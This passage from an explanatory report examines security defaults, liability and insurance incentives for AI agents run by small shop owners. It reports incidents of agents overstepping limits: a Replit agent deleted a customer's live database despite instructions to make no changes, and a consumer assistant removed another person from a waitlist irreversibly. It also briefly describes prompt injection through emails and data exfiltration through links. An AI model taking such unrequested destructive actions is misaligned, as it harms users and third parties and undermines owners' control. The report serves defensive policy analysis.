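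Free certificates seem to have done much more than free two-factor authentication did at Microsoft, probably in part because automatic renewal and help from hosting companies removed the effort as well as the price. The browser label also gave owners their own reason to act, since a shop whose page says "not secure" may lose sales, while the lack of encryption itself mostly endangers visitors. These changes overlapped, so the totals can't show how much each contributed.

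A similar label might help with agents. For instance, a payment company could tell customers that a shop's agent can send unlimited refunds. But an agent's permissions are usually hidden from outsiders, unlike a page's encryption, which a browser can check.

### Who sets the defaults for an agent

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agents among model developers, the deployers who provide the agent to users, the makers of tools and surrounding software, the outside services that agents interact with, and the users themselves. It expects deployers to isolate the agent, narrow its permissions, watch for odd behavior and keep logs where appropriate. Users decide what the agent is for and how much access to grant it.

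A shop owner who runs OpenClaw on her own computer is both deployer and user, so she has to do the most technical jobs without the training for them. If she rents an agent from a company, the company does most of those jobs. The same list of duties can therefore leave a builder with very little work or more than she can handle, depending on which product she picked.

The Forum's brief also separates fixed controls, such as a block on outside connections, from controls that estimate whether a message is an attack. An estimate will sometimes be wrong. A fixed control doesn't have to recognize the attack, and once it is on it doesn't need the owner's attention, so it makes a better default. The brief describes several that some developers already offer:

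- a "logged out" mode, in which the agent can act without the user's passwords
- permission to use sensitive information only once
- directories of vetted add-ons, although users can still install others
- a block on automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly listed, because an attacker can hide stolen data in a link

The brief doesn't measure how well these work or how many people use them. It also warns that limits make agents less useful, especially for recurring jobs. For example, an agent that updates a calendar from the inbox every morning would need new permission each time.

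Companies that make coding agents set some strong defaults early. When OpenAI launched its Codex agent in May 2025, the agent ran in an isolated environment without internet access. A few weeks later OpenAI let users turn on internet access but left it off by default. Anthropic added an optional sandbox to Claude Code that October and reported 84% fewer approval prompts in its own use. This suggests that isolation can reduce the owner's work as well as her risk, because an agent that can't reach anything important needs her approval less often.

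Other companies changed their settings after something went wrong. In July 2025 an agent on the app-building platform Replit deleted the live database of a customer who had told it to make no changes. Replit then began automatically separating the database the agent works on from the live one. OpenClaw now requires a login for any panel open to a network, but its sandbox is still off by default, which gives the agent unrestricted access to the owner's computer.

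On 30 April 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, announced guidance on agents written with CISA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (NSA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) covers five kinds of risk: excessive privileges, insecure design and configuration, unexpected behavior, connections between systems, and unclear accountability. According to CISA's summary (2026), one main recommendation is not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organizations to introduce agents gradually and use them only for low-risk tasks.

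The guidance is voluntary and is meant for government, critical infrastructure and industry. A shop owner who followed it would probably not let her agent send refunds at all. She is unlikely to read it, so it will help her mainly if the company that makes her agent builds its advice into the agent's settings.

That August, an ordinary consumer's AI assistant booked gym classes in Australia further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). It couldn't undo the removal. Nobody had attacked the assistant, and the user hadn't asked for either action. The person who lost a place had no say in how the assistant was set up, and the best protection would have been a booking system that refused such changes from any customer. The gym's software supplier could fix that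 once for every member, whatever their agents did.

### Insurance, certificates and liability

Incentives can come from outside the platform. Some insurers and clients, for example, expect firms to hold Cyber Essentials, a British security certificate. It requires firms to use two-factor authentication on cloud services that offer it and to install important security updates within 14 days. These measures would protect the login to the shop owner's control panel, but the scheme dates from 2014 and doesn't test whether an email can make an agent send refunds.

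The British government says that organizations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Firms that seek a certificate are probably more careful in other ways too, so the controls may not explain the whole difference. Only 5% of businesses in DSIT's survey held a certificate, so the incentive has so far been too weak to persuade most firms.

An insurer has two advantages over the shop owner. It sees claims from thousands of firms, so a quiet year at one shop doesn't mislead it, and it loses money when a claim succeeds. But it may check a firm's safeguards only after an attack. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer hit by ransomware. Travelers said the firm had overstated its use of two-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Making cover depend on such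 safeguards may make firms more careful, but it may also lead them to tick a box they don't understand and lose their cover when they need it. Insurers also have little history of claims involving agents, so they can't yet price the risk well.

Legal liability addresses the externality most directly, because it makes the owner pay for her customers' losses. It needn't cover all of them, since about 21p in the pound was enough to make the £200 safeguard worth buying. But even under full liability, if only one customer in five could trace a loss to her agent, she would expect to pay 20p in the pound and would still be slightly better off without the safeguard. Liability also has little effect on an owner who doesn't know about it or couldn't pay.

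The best-known evidence that liability changes security is an old comparison of American and British banks by Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge. When customers disputed cash-machine withdrawals, American banks had to refund them unless the bank could prove the customer was wrong, while British banks could usually leave the customer with the loss. Anderson reported that the American banks suffered less fraud although they spent less on security, apparently because they spent the money on measures that worked. The two countries differed in other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it favors placing liability on whoever can fix the system, which for agents will often be the platform.

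European law is moving partly in that direction. A revised product liability directive, which covers products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and lets people claim compensation for some kinds of harm without proving negligence. It won't cover the shop's own business losses, and a leak of customer data alone isn't grounds for a claim. Nobody can yet know whether the directive will change how companies set up their agents.

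### Where protection by default runs out

People can switch a default off, and they have more reason to do so with agents than with logins. Giving a second proof of identity at login takes the average person less than half an hour a year. If the agent came with a ban on reading mail from strangers, the shop owner would remove it on the first day because she needs the agent to read that mail. Microsoft's figures of 80% and 94% are therefore a poor guide to defaults that take away something the owner needs. She is more likely to keep a £100 daily limit on refunds, provided she rarely refunds that much.

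Strict settings may also drive builders to a looser product. Microsoft's consumer requirement didn't have this effect, but moving to a new email address is a lot of trouble. *Two factor authentication across package registries* (2026) reports that Docker Hub, Hex.pm and Clojars offer two-factor authentication without requiring it, while Packagist has announced plans to require it. Developers can't easily pick the laxest registry, since most registries serve one programming language. Switching is easier for the shop owner, who can replace her agent in an afternoon.

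If strict settings drive some owners to riskier products, whether that cancels the benefit depends on how many leave. Suppose 1,000 owners each face a 2% yearly risk, so attackers succeed against 20 of them a year. A platform's new settings cut the risk to 0.4% for those who stay, but those who leave choose a product with a 4% risk. The total would stay below 20 unless more than 44% of owners left. Few products lose that many customers over a security setting, so the possibility of losing some is more a reason to keep strict settings convenient than a reason to avoid them.

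A default protects only against what its designers had in mind. Microsoft's requirement for Azure applies to people and exempts the accounts that programs use to log in, so it doesn't cover an agent with its own account. Checks before publication can have similar gaps. In the spring of 2025, researchers found that 170 of 1,645 apps built with Lovable exposed data to outsiders because the rules on who could read it were missing or faulty. Lovable had just introduced a security scan, but it checked only whether such rules existed, not whether they worked. An owner whose app passed could reasonably have believed it was safe.

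Platform makers have some of the same reasons as builders to neglect defenses. Most of the losses fall on their customers and their customers' customers, and a powerful agent sells better than a restricted one. GitHub announced its requirement after attackers took over npm packages, and Replit separated its databases after one was deleted.

A platform learns about attacks faster than its users can. Meyer and colleagues estimate that about 99% of business accounts without two-factor authentication went five months in 2022 without a break-in, so their owners had no experience to suggest that anything was wrong. Across all of Microsoft's customers, the other 1% came to about 7 million accounts. When a company adopts a rule based on numbers like these, even after an incident, most of the people it protects have never been attacked.

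The platform's advantage is smallest for attacks that are new to everyone, because it has seen no incidents either. The most useful defaults against these attacks are limits on what an agent can do no matter who gives it orders, such as caps on refunds and a ban on exporting the whole customer list. These defaults also restrict the product the most, so a company that competes on what its agent can do has a commercial reason to leave them off.
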